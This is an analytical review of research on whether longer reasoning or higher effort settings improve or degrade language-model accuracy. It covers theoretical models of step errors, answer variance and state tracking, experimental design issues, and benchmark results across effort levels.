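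*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests whether models can ignore instructions that appear inside reference text. Turning reasoning on made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this, while larger models with a different architecture benefited. The paper only compares reasoning with no reasoning, so it doesn't show what happens as reasoning gets longer.

More recent models have mostly improved or stayed level at higher effort settings. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests the scientific judgement of AI agents, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning and GPT-6 Astra improved by a factor of about two. On a test of word meanings in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 93.7% at low effort to 94.6% at the highest setting, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 92.2% to 91.8%. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026)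 contains 85 visual questions that are easy for people. GPT-5.5 rose from 2.4% to 10.6% on them at nearly a hundred times the cost, and Claude Fable 5 didn't improve at 31 times the cost.

Individual tasks still go from solved to unsolved as effort increases. Sun and colleagues ran eight models on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, and every model failed some tasks at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort, it solved five new tasks but lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. That drop could be due to chance, because a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting. When they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often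 as chance would predict.

None of these studies repeats the counting questions, the grade predictions or the zebra puzzles with a model from late 2026, so it is not known whether current models would still do worse on them with a larger budget. Testing this would be inexpensive because Gema and colleagues have published the questions and code.

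## Why there can be a best reasoning length

In two open models, accuracy on GPQA and AIME rose with the reasoning budget, levelled off and then dipped slightly. Researchers have proposed at least three reasons why such a curve would peak: mistakes add up over many steps, answers become more random, or models lose track of where they are in a long calculation. Each explanation has a supporting mathematical model and experiment, but most of the experiments fit more than one explanation.

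### Step errors

Suppose a model has to work out a sum with 24 additions. It can do one addition per step, which is easy but takes 24 steps, or six per step, which is harder but takes only four. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, derive a best number of steps from this trade-off. Their argument has four premises:

1. The final answer is right only if every step is right.
2. Smaller steps are easier to calculate.
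3. Before each calculation, the model has to pick out the right piece of the problem, and it can get this wrong however small the piece is.
4. Within one solution, the error rates are the same at every step.

Let T be the number of additions and N the number of steps. M is the model's capability, roughly how many additions it can manage in one step, and C is the longest problem its training prepared it for. In the simplest version, the chance of picking the wrong piece is T/C and the chance of miscalculating is T/(NM). Accuracy is then

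A(N) = α · [ (1 − T/C) · (1 − T/(NM)) ]^N

where α doesn't depend on N. To find the best N, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero. With x for the chance of miscalculating a step, T/(NM), this gives

ln(1 − x) + x/(1 − x) = −ln(1 − T/C)

For small errors, the left side is about x²/2 and the right side about T/C, so x is about √(2T/C) and the best number of steps is about

N* ≈ √(TC/2) / M

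The exact solution is N* = T·Z / (M(Z + 1)), where Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e). W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which solves w·e^w = y for w.

The best error rate per step doesn't depend on M. A model that is twice as capable can do twice as many additions per step at that rate, so it needs half as many steps. Harder problems need more steps, but a problem with four times as many additions needs only about twice as many, each about twice as large. These are the accuracies in percent for C = 1,200 and α = 1:

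| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 additions, M = 30 | 19.6 | 34.6 | 37.1 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 37.5 | 36.6 | 34.3 | 27.3 |
| 24 additions, M = 60 | 58.8 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 58.6 | 56.4 | 52.2 | 41.1 |
| 48 additions, M = 60 | 19.2 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 | 34.1 | 33.2 | 31.1 | 26.8 | 16.6 |

The weaker model does best with four or five steps and the stronger one with two. When the problem is twice as long, the stronger model does best with three.

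Splitting the problem helps little in this version, because the expected number of miscalculations is N · T/(NM) = T/M, whatever N is. Accuracy therefore can't exceed e^(−T/M), or 45% in the top row. Wu and colleagues also give a more general version, in which the calculation error can follow any curve that falls more and more slowly as N grows. They prove that very long solutions always fail in this version, and find a lower bound on the best length. The bound moves in the expected directions, but this doesn't prove that the best length does too.

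### Tests of the step-error model

Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on sums like these, with a marker in the prompt that set the number of additions per step. The best length was longer for sums with more additions and shorter for models with more layers. On sums with 24 additions, one model was 96% accurate with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. This is strong evidence that length itself can affect accuracy, because the researchers set the length and kept the problems the same.

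The same numbers are some evidence against the fourth premise, though. If each of the 24 small steps had been no riskier than each of the 12 larger ones, accuracy with 24 steps would have been at least 0.89² = 79%. It was 68%, so steps may have become riskier in longer solutions. But each setting had only about 100 sums, so the 11-point gap could be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues found similar trends in larger models. On hard competition problems, the best length fell from 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 steps for one with 72 billion. For the smallest model, the best length also correlated with question difficulty (r = 0.57). The researchers used examples in the prompt to encourage longer and shorter solutions but didn't fix the length, so some solutions may have been long because the model was struggling.

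These trends also fit other theories. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) derives them from a trade-off between underfitting and overfitting. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts that larger models need shorter reasoning, and criticises Wu and colleagues for relying on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty. In its own experiments, the hardest AIME problems had no clear best length. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports a peak for a range of models on ten logical tasks, but a peak alone doesn't show which theory is right. Stronger image models, which don't reason in steps, also seemed to reach their turning point earlier.

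### More varied answers

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, argue that longer thinking makes a model's answers more varied without making the model better at the problem. If its typical answer is wrong, some variety makes the model more likely to give the right one. Too much variety spreads the answers so widely that few of them are right.

In their model, an answer is a single number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. The reward is another bell curve of width w around the correct answer, and D is the distance between the two centres. The expected reward is

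E = 1/√(2π(w² + s²)) · exp( −D² / (2(w² + s²)) )

As s grows, the exponential rises because more answers land near the correct one, while the fraction in front falls because the answers spread out. The reward peaks where w² + s² = D². If D is smaller than w, there is no peak and extra spread only does harm. Here are some values for w = 1:

| Spread of answers, s | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
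| Typical answer is 3 away from the correct one | 0.030 | 0.073 | 0.081 | 0.066 | 0.038 |
| Typical answer is correct | 0.282 | 0.178 | 0.134 | 0.078 | 0.040 |

To test this, Ghosal and colleagues used the "Wait" method on three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained on its outputs. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 thinking tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. They also sampled several final answers at each length and calculated their entropy, which is zero if all the answers agree. Entropy rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136. On MATH-500, entropy first rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, then later reached 3.0 while accuracy fell below its starting level.

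The answers became more varied, but this would happen under almost any explanation of the decline, because different runs go wrong in different ways. The experiment therefore doesn't show that variety caused the decline.

Ghosal and colleagues also call the early gains largely an illusion, which seems doubtful. In their model, extra spread helps only on questions where the typical answer is wrong. But the smallest language model already got 82% of GSM8K right, so most of its typical answers were probably correct. The bell curve for the reward also gives credit for near misses, which a mathematics test doesn't, and random guesses would rarely be exactly right. On MATH-500, an entropy of 0.12 is roughly what you would get if 97 or 98 of every 100 answers agreed. The model more likely used the extra tokens to correct some mistakes.

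They propose "parallel thinking" instead, a majority vote among several separate attempts within the same total budget. With 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question, enough for about 40 attempts of normal length, voting raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points, whereas one long attempt lowered it by 11.8. This is a good practical reason to prefer voting on such tasks, but it doesn't support the variance explanation, because voting can help regardless of what causes the wrong answers.

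### Limits on tracking state

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, study tasks in which a model must keep an exact record of a changing state. In the main task, the model must turn one ordering of a list into another by swapping neighbouring items, so a single mistake about the current order carries into every later step. They argue that a model recovers the current state by attending to what it has already written. As that text grows, attention spreads more thinly and the model reads the state less reliably.

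In their model, the chance of an error therefore rises with the position d of the step:

ε(d) = ε₀ + g·d

and the chance that the first m steps are all correct is at most

exp( −ε₀·m − g·m(m + 1)/2 )

For GPT-4o, they estimate ε₀ = 0.02 and g = 0.001, so the error rate rises from about 2% at the start to 5% at step 30. By this formula, accuracy drops to 50% after about 22 swaps, compared with about 35 if the error rate had stayed at 2%. They call this 50% point the deterministic horizon. It was between 19 and 31 swaps for the twelve models they tested, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. On problems with more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% on their own and 76% to 94% when they could call an exact solver.

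The main difference from the step-error model is the fourth premise. Wu and colleagues assume that step 25 of a solution is no riskier than step 5, while Guo and colleagues expect it to be riskier even if the two steps are equally hard.

To test their account against rival explanations, Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of optimal length. They expected a gain of less than 3 percentage points if the limit was architectural, and at least 5 if the model had merely learned to prefer the wrong length. The gain was 0.9 points. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning produced similarly small gains of 0.6 to 1.2 points across the models.

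This counts against the idea that models could track the state well if they chose a better length. It is less relevant to the step-error model, which is about what a model can calculate, not what it prefers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they devised the rival predictions themselves rather than taking them from Wu and colleagues. They also use "optimal" to mean the fewest swaps that solve the problem, while Wu and colleagues use it to mean the length at which the model is most accurate. The test used only one small model.

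The accuracy curve itself doesn't separate the two either. Guo and colleagues found that a rising error rate fits it much better than a constant one. But in the step-error formula, the error rate is constant only within a solution. It is higher on longer problems because of the T/C term. With one swap per step, N equals T and the logarithm of accuracy is about −T/M − T²/C, which has the same form as the logarithm of the bound above. If M = 50 and C = 2,000, the two models give nearly identical accuracies, in percent:

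| Swaps needed | 10 | 22 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rises with position in the solution | 77.5 | 50.0 | 34.5 | 10.3 |
| Error rises with length of the problem | 77.7 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o, measured | 78 | about 50 | 34 | |

The proposed mechanism is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues measured how quickly attention spreads out in open models and calculated that this spreading accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors required by their theoretical model. They attribute the rest to a decline in attention to the most important tokens, but they didn't measure that decline.

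This experiment is also limited as evidence for a best reasoning length because it shows that longer problems are harder, not that more reasoning on a given problem does harm. When the prompt encouraged longer reasoning, accuracy didn't fall.

### Recovery from inserted errors

The formulas for step errors and for state tracking both assume that one wrong step ruins the answer. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this by tampering with models' reasoning. They took 600 mathematics problems that all nine of their models could solve and cut off each model's reasoning at one of five points. Then they inserted text such as a wrong step, a false fact or a Wikipedia paragraph, and let the model continue eight times.

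The models nearly always recovered in most of the eight continuations, though the smallest did so less reliably. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps with reasoning in between. Recovery took extra computation, as a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer in eight models and almost five times as long in the ninth.

Longer reasoning does much less harm if the model can repair its errors. Suppose a correct solution goes wrong with probability 0.02 at each step. If errors are permanent, only 36% of solutions are still correct after 50 steps. If the model notices and repairs an existing error with probability 0.2 at each step, accuracy levels off at 0.2/0.22, or 91%. This is the same effect as contraction in image samplers. Accuracy would fall below that level only if errors became more frequent or harder to repair as the reasoning got longer.

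However, the experiment probably overstates how well models repair their own errors. It includes only problems that every model had already solved, and the inserted steps may have been easier to notice because another model wrote them. A model that misreads a question may keep misreading it when it checks its work. It may also be less likely to doubt a wrong step written in its own style. When the researchers rewrote a model's earlier reasoning in a more assertive style without changing the content, the share of later sentences that expressed doubt halved, and accuracy fell more consistently than with any other change.

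Insertions near the start also did more damage than those near the end. If models gradually lose track of their state, one might expect later insertions to do more damage, but by then a model has often finished most of the task.

### How success falls with problem size

If models repaired every error, accuracy wouldn't depend much on how long a problem is. It does. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave simple tasks to five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. The tasks were adding numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. They varied the size n of each task from 2 to 500 items and found that the chance of success falls about exponentially:

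p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate for very small problems, p∞ is the rate for very large ones, and ν sets how quickly success declines. For addition, ν was about 26 in the smallest model and 364 in the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6.

We would expect an exponential decline if each extra number added the same small risk of an error that the model never corrects. So some errors do go uncorrected, although von Recum and colleagues found good recovery in several of the same models. If the risk per number rose along the way, success would fall faster than exponentially. The exponential decline is therefore some evidence against a rising error rate, at least for addition, where the model only has to remember a running total. But Laber and colleagues compared different versions of the exponential curve and didn't test a curve that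 falls faster.

The step-error model predicts that stronger models should do best with fewer steps, but the larger models' correct solutions were no shorter than the smaller models'. This result doesn't clearly contradict the prediction, because all five models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and their solution lengths may reflect that training rather than the length that works best for each model.

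### When reasoning traces help

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) tested whether breaking a problem into steps makes it easier. They collected more than 23 million logical statements with proofs. They trained some models to write a proof before judging a statement true or false, and others to judge it immediately. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

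Writing the proof before answering usually helped on varied problems that need few steps. On problems with little variety and long proofs, models that answered immediately did better. The gap reached 50 percentage points for 7-billion-parameter models on statements about the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole.

The main reason was that the models that wrote proofs often kept writing and never reached a verdict, even though they made fewer ordinary mistakes about what was true or false. None of the three explanations covers this kind of failure. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), the researchers' own summary, suggests that long traces dilute the information needed for the answer, which is close to the argument about tracking state. But Tong and colleagues derived that idea from a simpler task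 and warn against using it to explain how large language models fail. They also trained their models on ready-made proofs, while reasoning models largely learn from whether their final answers are correct.

### What would separate the explanations

The clearest test would compare equally hard steps early and late in solutions to problems of the same length. The error rate should be the same at both points if step errors alone explain the peak, but higher later if models lose track of the state. Researchers could then delete the earlier reasoning, leaving only the original problem and the correct current state, and let the model continue. If accumulated text is the cause, the late error rate should fall to the early rate. Guo and colleagues did shorten the context window without affecting the horizon, but the window was still far longer than the reasoning, so the model lost nothing it needed.

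Testing the variance explanation requires a different measurement, taken while accuracy is still rising. On GSM8K, a test would run the smallest model many times on each question at 385 and at 1,100 tokens, then check how often the most common answer is correct. If longer thinking only spreads the answers more widely around the same centre, the most common answer should not be correct more often at 1,100 tokens, even though average accuracy is higher. If it is correct more often, the early gain comes from the model getting better at solving the problems.

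## Whether longer reasoning causes the errors found with it

Long reasoning and wrong answers often occur together, but this doesn't show that the length caused the errors. A model also writes more on hard questions, which it would get wrong more often however much it wrote. An experiment's evidence about the cause depends on why some answers were longer than others.

### Comparing long answers with short ones

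Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. A model spends 1,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% of them right. It spends 5,000 tokens on each hard question and gets 30% right. Suppose also that the model would do equally well on any question with more or fewer tokens. The short answers will still be correct 90% of the time and the long ones 30%, and the resulting correlation of −0.61 between length and correctness comes entirely from difficulty.

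The comparison can even make longer reasoning seem harmful when it helps. If the model would have solved only 10% of the hard questions with 1,000 tokens, the extra 4,000 tokens tripled its accuracy on those questions, yet the long answers are still 60 points less accurate than the short ones. Limiting all reasoning to 1,000 tokens would then lose 20 of the 120 correct answers.

### Ranking answers to the same question

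Researchers can remove the effect of difficulty by comparing several answers to the same question. Gema and colleagues did this in their natural setup, where they ranked each model's five answers to a question by length.

But two attempts at the same question can also differ. Let all questions be equally hard, and suppose that the model gets confused on one attempt in five, perhaps because it misreads a clue. A confused attempt takes 5,000 tokens and is right 30% of the time, while a clear one takes 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. Length again does nothing by itself. These are the results of ranking five attempts by length, in percent:

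| | Shortest | Second | Third | Fourth | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused attempts | 0.03 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 26.3 | 67.2 |
| Accuracy | 90.0 | 89.6 | 86.5 | 74.2 | 49.7 |

The model has a 20% chance of getting confused on each attempt, so at least one of five attempts is confused 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and the longest attempt is then a confused one. Accuracy therefore drops by 40 points from the shortest to the longest answers, even though stopping the model earlier wouldn't have corrected any of them.

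One objection to the study by Gema and colleagues is that this kind of confusion could explain its results. A model that gets stuck may write more and also answer wrongly, even if the prompt asks for the same budget every time. The study controls for question difficulty but not for what went wrong on a particular attempt.

This is a good objection to the natural setup, but it is much weaker against the controlled one, where Gema and colleagues averaged all answers with the same requested budget, whatever their actual length. A confused answer that runs long is still counted under the budget that was requested. Confusion can therefore lower accuracy at large budgets only if requesting more reasoning makes confusion more common, in which case the request is the cause.

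DeepSeek-R1 declined steeply on the counting task only in the natural setup, as we would expect if confusion explained the decline. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both setups, so confusion that merely accompanies long answers can't fully explain its decline.

### Requesting a budget

Asking for a budget is similar to a medical trial in which researchers offer a drug to some patients and not to others. The comparison is fair because the researchers decide who gets the offer, but it measures the effect of the offer, and some patients won't take the drug. Models don't follow budgets exactly either. If the request affects accuracy only by changing the length, one can correct for this:

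effect per token = change in accuracy / change in average number of tokens

For example, if a larger budget raises the average length from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and lowers accuracy by 5 points, the estimated effect is a loss of 5 points per 1,000 tokens.

The estimate is wrong if asking a model to reason longer also affects its answers in other ways. Gema and colleagues combined their token budgets with phrases such as "think harder" and "ultrathink". These phrases may lead a model to treat a trivial question as a trick question, in which case the wording would partly cause the errors. The researchers included the natural setup, which doesn't mention budgets, to avoid this problem. Each setup has a weakness that the other lacks, so a decline in both is more convincing than a larger decline in one.

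In the zero-token condition, the researchers switched off Claude's thinking mode and gave DeepSeek-R1 an empty reasoning section. A model without reasoning may work differently from one that reasons briefly, so comparisons between two budgets above zero are better evidence about the effect of length. Even in those comparisons, models can differ in how much they write. Gema and colleagues note that o3 may have resisted the mathematical distractors partly because it reasoned less than the other models.

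### Cutting a run short or forcing it to continue

Another method is to cut a finished run at, say, 1,000 tokens and make the model answer there. The early and final answers then come from the same attempt, with the same question and the same confusion. In the example above, the remaining 4,000 tokens did harm if the confused attempts were right 60% of the time at 1,000 tokens, but not if they were right 30% of the time, as they were at the end.

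Researchers have to choose in advance where to cut the reasoning. Otherwise they have the same problem as ideal stopping, which uses the answer key to pick the stopping point and so counts lucky guesses as successes. The method may also underestimate the accuracy of short reasoning, since the model wasn't told that it would have to answer so soon. If it had been given a limit of 1,000 tokens, it might have skipped a side calculation and finished.

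When software forces a model to continue by adding "Wait", it extends every run, so neither difficulty nor confusion determines which runs get longer. If accuracy falls, the forced continuation caused it.

It is less clear that ordinary long reasoning would have the same effect. Reasoning models learn from runs that they end themselves, so they have little practice at continuing after they have finished. Adding "Wait" also suggests that the answer is wrong, because the word often introduces a correction in a model's own reasoning. This may lead the model to change some correct answers.

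Some of the experiments also go far beyond normal use. The decline Ghosal and colleagues found on GSM8K, for example, extends to about 41 times the original length, and few users would let a model reason for that long about a school mathematics problem. Repeating the experiment with "Wait" replaced by a neutral phrase, such as a request to write out the solution again, would show how much of the decline comes from that word.

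### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers can also make a model reason for longer by giving it a larger problem. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

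The reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size they also began to write less, although they had tokens left. On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well or better, and the reasoning models often found the correct solution early but then explored wrong ones.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), which lists the AI model Claude Opus as its first author, made two main objections. One was that the models had to write out every move. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks require 32,767. At about ten tokens per move, that is around 330,000 tokens, five times the models' limit. When Opus and Lawsen instead asked models for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, they could write it.

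Their other objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, several pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the models still scored zero for failing.

The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but the one about output limits explains only the failures on the largest towers. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and the models still began to fail at around eight disks, which need only 255 moves. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

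This dispute is mostly about what the models can do, and it provides little evidence on whether longer reasoning causes errors. Larger puzzles are harder and also need longer solutions, so difficulty and length rise together, as in the example with easy and hard questions. Longer solutions do give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete 77% of 255-move solutions without a mistake but only 36% of 1,023-move solutions. However, the puzzle requires those moves, so stopping earlier would guarantee failure.

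### What developers recommend

Users of current models usually choose an effort level, and model developers describe the higher levels fairly cautiously. OpenAI, using GPT-6.2 Astra as its example, says that a model at higher effort thinks more completely and gives better responses. But in *Reasoning models*, OpenAI advises using xhigh, the level above high, only if a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. GPT-5.6 also has a level called max. OpenAI recommends it for demanding tasks that need more exploration and checking, and suggests comparing it with xhigh. The default for GPT-6.1 Sol is medium.

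Vaibhav Srivastav, an OpenAI employee, recommends starting at a low reasoning level and raising it only when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staffer maps out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's five reasoning levels fits*.

Anthropic's documentation mentions harm more directly. *LLM Reasoning Modes (3/6)* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's table of effort levels, reports that the max level adds small gains at considerable cost on most work and can lead to overthinking on tasks that need less intelligence or an answer in a fixed format. The table recommends xhigh for programming runs of more than half an hour with budgets in the millions of tokens, but it contains no measurements of how quality changes over such long runs.

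Anthropic's guide to prompting Claude Fable 5.1 recommends that developers start at the high level and then test every other level, even if they already did this with Fable 5. The same level name can mean a different amount of thinking in a different model. Fable 5.1 improves on Fable 5 most at the higher levels. At medium, the two perform about equally and Fable 5.1 costs less.

High effort can also cause failures unrelated to bad reasoning. Anthropic warns that long tasks at xhigh or max can reach the token limit, and advises developers to leave room for the output. An evaluation that marks unfinished answers as wrong may appear to show overthinking when the model actually ran out of tokens. At low effort, Fable 5.1 may answer from memory when it should have searched.

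### Effort levels on agent tasks

The top effort setting can help a great deal on hard tasks, as it did for Fable 5 in programming. Results are much less regular in *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on financial research at every effort level each model supports.

In this test, a model writes a program that ranks about 3,000 Chinese stocks. It can try up to five versions on data from 2022 and 2023, and then submits one, which the researchers run on data from 2024. The score, out of 100, depends mostly on investment returns and gives more weight to 2024:

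| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | | 47.2 | 47.2 | 43.7 | 51.3 | 50.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | | 38.5 | 49.8 | 42.9 | 51.1 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33.1 | 41.2 | 39.5 | 41.5 | 44.8 | 47.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | 30.2 | 44.3 | 39.9 | 41.9 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | | 41.5 | 43.0 | 35.4 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | | 35.0 | 39.4 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 40.9 |
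| GLM-5.3 | | | | 38.7 | | 38.9 |
| Kimi K3 | | 38.3 | | 31.4 | | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.0 | 36.5 | | 36.0 | | 35.9 |

Six of the nine models did best below their highest effort level, and Qian and colleagues conclude that more effort doesn't reliably raise the score. They are right, but this doesn't mean that the highest level does harm. Each score comes from a single run. If effort made no difference, a model with five levels would score best at the top level only one time in five. Adding up these chances for all nine models gives an expected 2.4 that score best at the top level, and three did.

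There is better evidence that the lowest level is too low. Six models had their worst score there, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. That figure warrants some caution because the pattern was noticed only after looking at the table. The scores seem to improve from the lowest level to the next and then mostly vary at random.

One design decision could account for much of this variation. At xhigh and max, Astra added a rule to hold cash unless recent stock prices had been rising. In the xhigh run, this rule appeared only in the fourth and fifth versions, after feedback had shown losses in both earlier years. The rule then kept the portfolio in cash during a sharp fall in early 2024. Astra's runs at lower effort lacked this rule and stayed invested nearly every day. More reasoning may make a model more likely to add the rule, or those two runs may have been lucky. Repeated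 runs at each level would show which explanation is right.

More effort can also change how an agent works without changing the result much. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 negotiated supply contracts in 720 runs at three effort levels. It reached a deal every time, averaging 2.95 rounds at low effort and 2.53 at high effort. The buyer's share of the gains stayed between 36.5% and 41.4%, with no significant differences between levels. The value of the extra computation depends on how much the parties care about speed.

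The software around an agent can also affect its results. GPT-5.6 Sol initially scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted the history as it grew. In one game, no leading model gets past the first level with the official software, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. If the software discards an agent's earlier reasoning, additional reasoning may look useless only because the agent can't build on it.

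### A trading study with inconclusive results

*The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports a more controlled test of reasoning in finance. DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored the same 100 US stocks on 241 days in 2024. The models received numerical data, news that named the companies, or news with the names removed. A fixed procedure then bought the ten highest-scoring stocks, bet against the ten lowest-scoring, held each position for five days and subtracted trading costs.

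The main comparison was between low reasoning and no reasoning (or minimal reasoning for Gemini, where users can't reliably turn it off). Three models and three kinds of input gave nine comparisons. Low reasoning did better in six and worse in three, but every confidence interval included zero.

These results show no clear effect, but they are too imprecise to rule out a large one. For DeepSeek with numerical data, the estimated benefit was 6.2 basis points a day (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points), with a 95% interval from −7.2 to 19.6. Over a year of 252 trading days, that is anything from a loss of about 18% of the capital to a gain of about 49%. Even the narrowest of the nine intervals covers about 11% a year in either direction. Chen and Wang considered a gain of 0.25 basis points a day (about 0.6% a year) worthwhile, but an experiment this noisy would almost certainly miss it.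 They rightly call the comparisons inconclusive and don't claim that the effect is zero.

The GPT comparisons are also a weak test of longer reasoning, because GPT did very little extra reasoning. Dividing its total reasoning tokens at low effort by the number of tasks gives about 90 tokens per batch of 25 stocks, while DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 per batch across its three reasoning levels.

Chen and Wang did find one case of harm. They selected 48 of the days without looking at the returns and obtained three sets of scores for each model. With anonymous news, DeepSeek earned 9.0 basis points a day less at low reasoning than with none (interval −16.2 to −1.8). Low reasoning earned less in all three sets, so the difference probably wasn't due to randomness in DeepSeek's answers.

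But the three sets covered the same days in the same market, so the result could still be due to bad luck on those days. Over the whole year, the same comparison gave a small gain of 1.4 basis points. There were also nine comparisons of this kind. If they were independent, at least one result this extreme would occur by chance about one time in eight.

DeepSeek's returns also didn't rise or fall steadily with reasoning effort. On the same 48 days, with news that named the companies, DeepSeek earned 8.5 basis points a day less with low reasoning than with none. It did about as badly with high reasoning, and maximum reasoning recovered 4.6 basis points of the loss. Someone who compared only high with maximum would conclude that more reasoning helps, although DeepSeek did better with no reasoning than with either.

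Reasoning had a clearer effect on whether the models followed the required output format. With named news, Gemini gave 54 unusable responses out of 964 at minimal reasoning and 14 at low reasoning, but GPT's unusable responses to numerical data rose from 4 to 14. Neither change led to a reliable difference in returns.

### When the model misreads the picture

More reasoning seems to help least when a model has misread an image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four similar questions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they passed only 85.8% of the groups on average when they had to be right consistently.

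Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved accuracy far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones.

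The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions may have contributed to this. They based a group on a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four tries. If those models were reasoning when tested, the selection would have removed many questions that reasoning can solve. But the text questions were selected the same way, and reasoning still helped more with those.

A likely explanation is that more text can't supply a detail the model missed in the image. If it didn't register the steam above one mug, it can recount the mugs and get the same wrong answer. *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand body movements, found a similar pattern. Reasoning helped most on questions about motion, which often involve counting. On questions about the position of the body, which depend most on perception, most models did about the same or worse with reasoning.

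Extra computation may do more good if the model can use it to re-examine an image. Anthropic suggests giving Fable 5.1 tools to crop and enlarge images when it overlooks details in charts and crowded pictures. But in Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), where models could run code and inspect scientific images, they often got questions wrong even after examining the images at length. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, though Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

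These are two different models, so the comparison doesn't show what either would gain from more inspection. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 64%, but Artificial Analysis reported its results only at high effort. Running the same model on the same images at several effort levels would show whether more inspection helps.

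## Drift when a model revises its own work

In self-refinement, a model criticises its own output and rewrites it, often over several rounds. Each round can correct a mistake, leave it in place, or replace something correct with something wrong. If the model introduces errors often enough, the output drifts further from the correct answer with each round.

### Revision with and without outside feedback

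In self-refinement, the model's own judgement is the only source of criticism. When a model instead writes a program, runs it against a set of tests and rewrites it after a failure, it gets new information from the failed test.

The idea became popular in 2023 with *Self-Refine* by Madaan and colleagues, who had a model write feedback on its draft and then a new version. The gains were largest on tasks such as dialogue replies and rewriting a review in the opposite tone, where there is no single correct answer and a second draft can usually add something. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, put the average gain at 20% but note that mathematics improved only modestly. (A revised draft can also please a judge without being better, a problem for the next section.)

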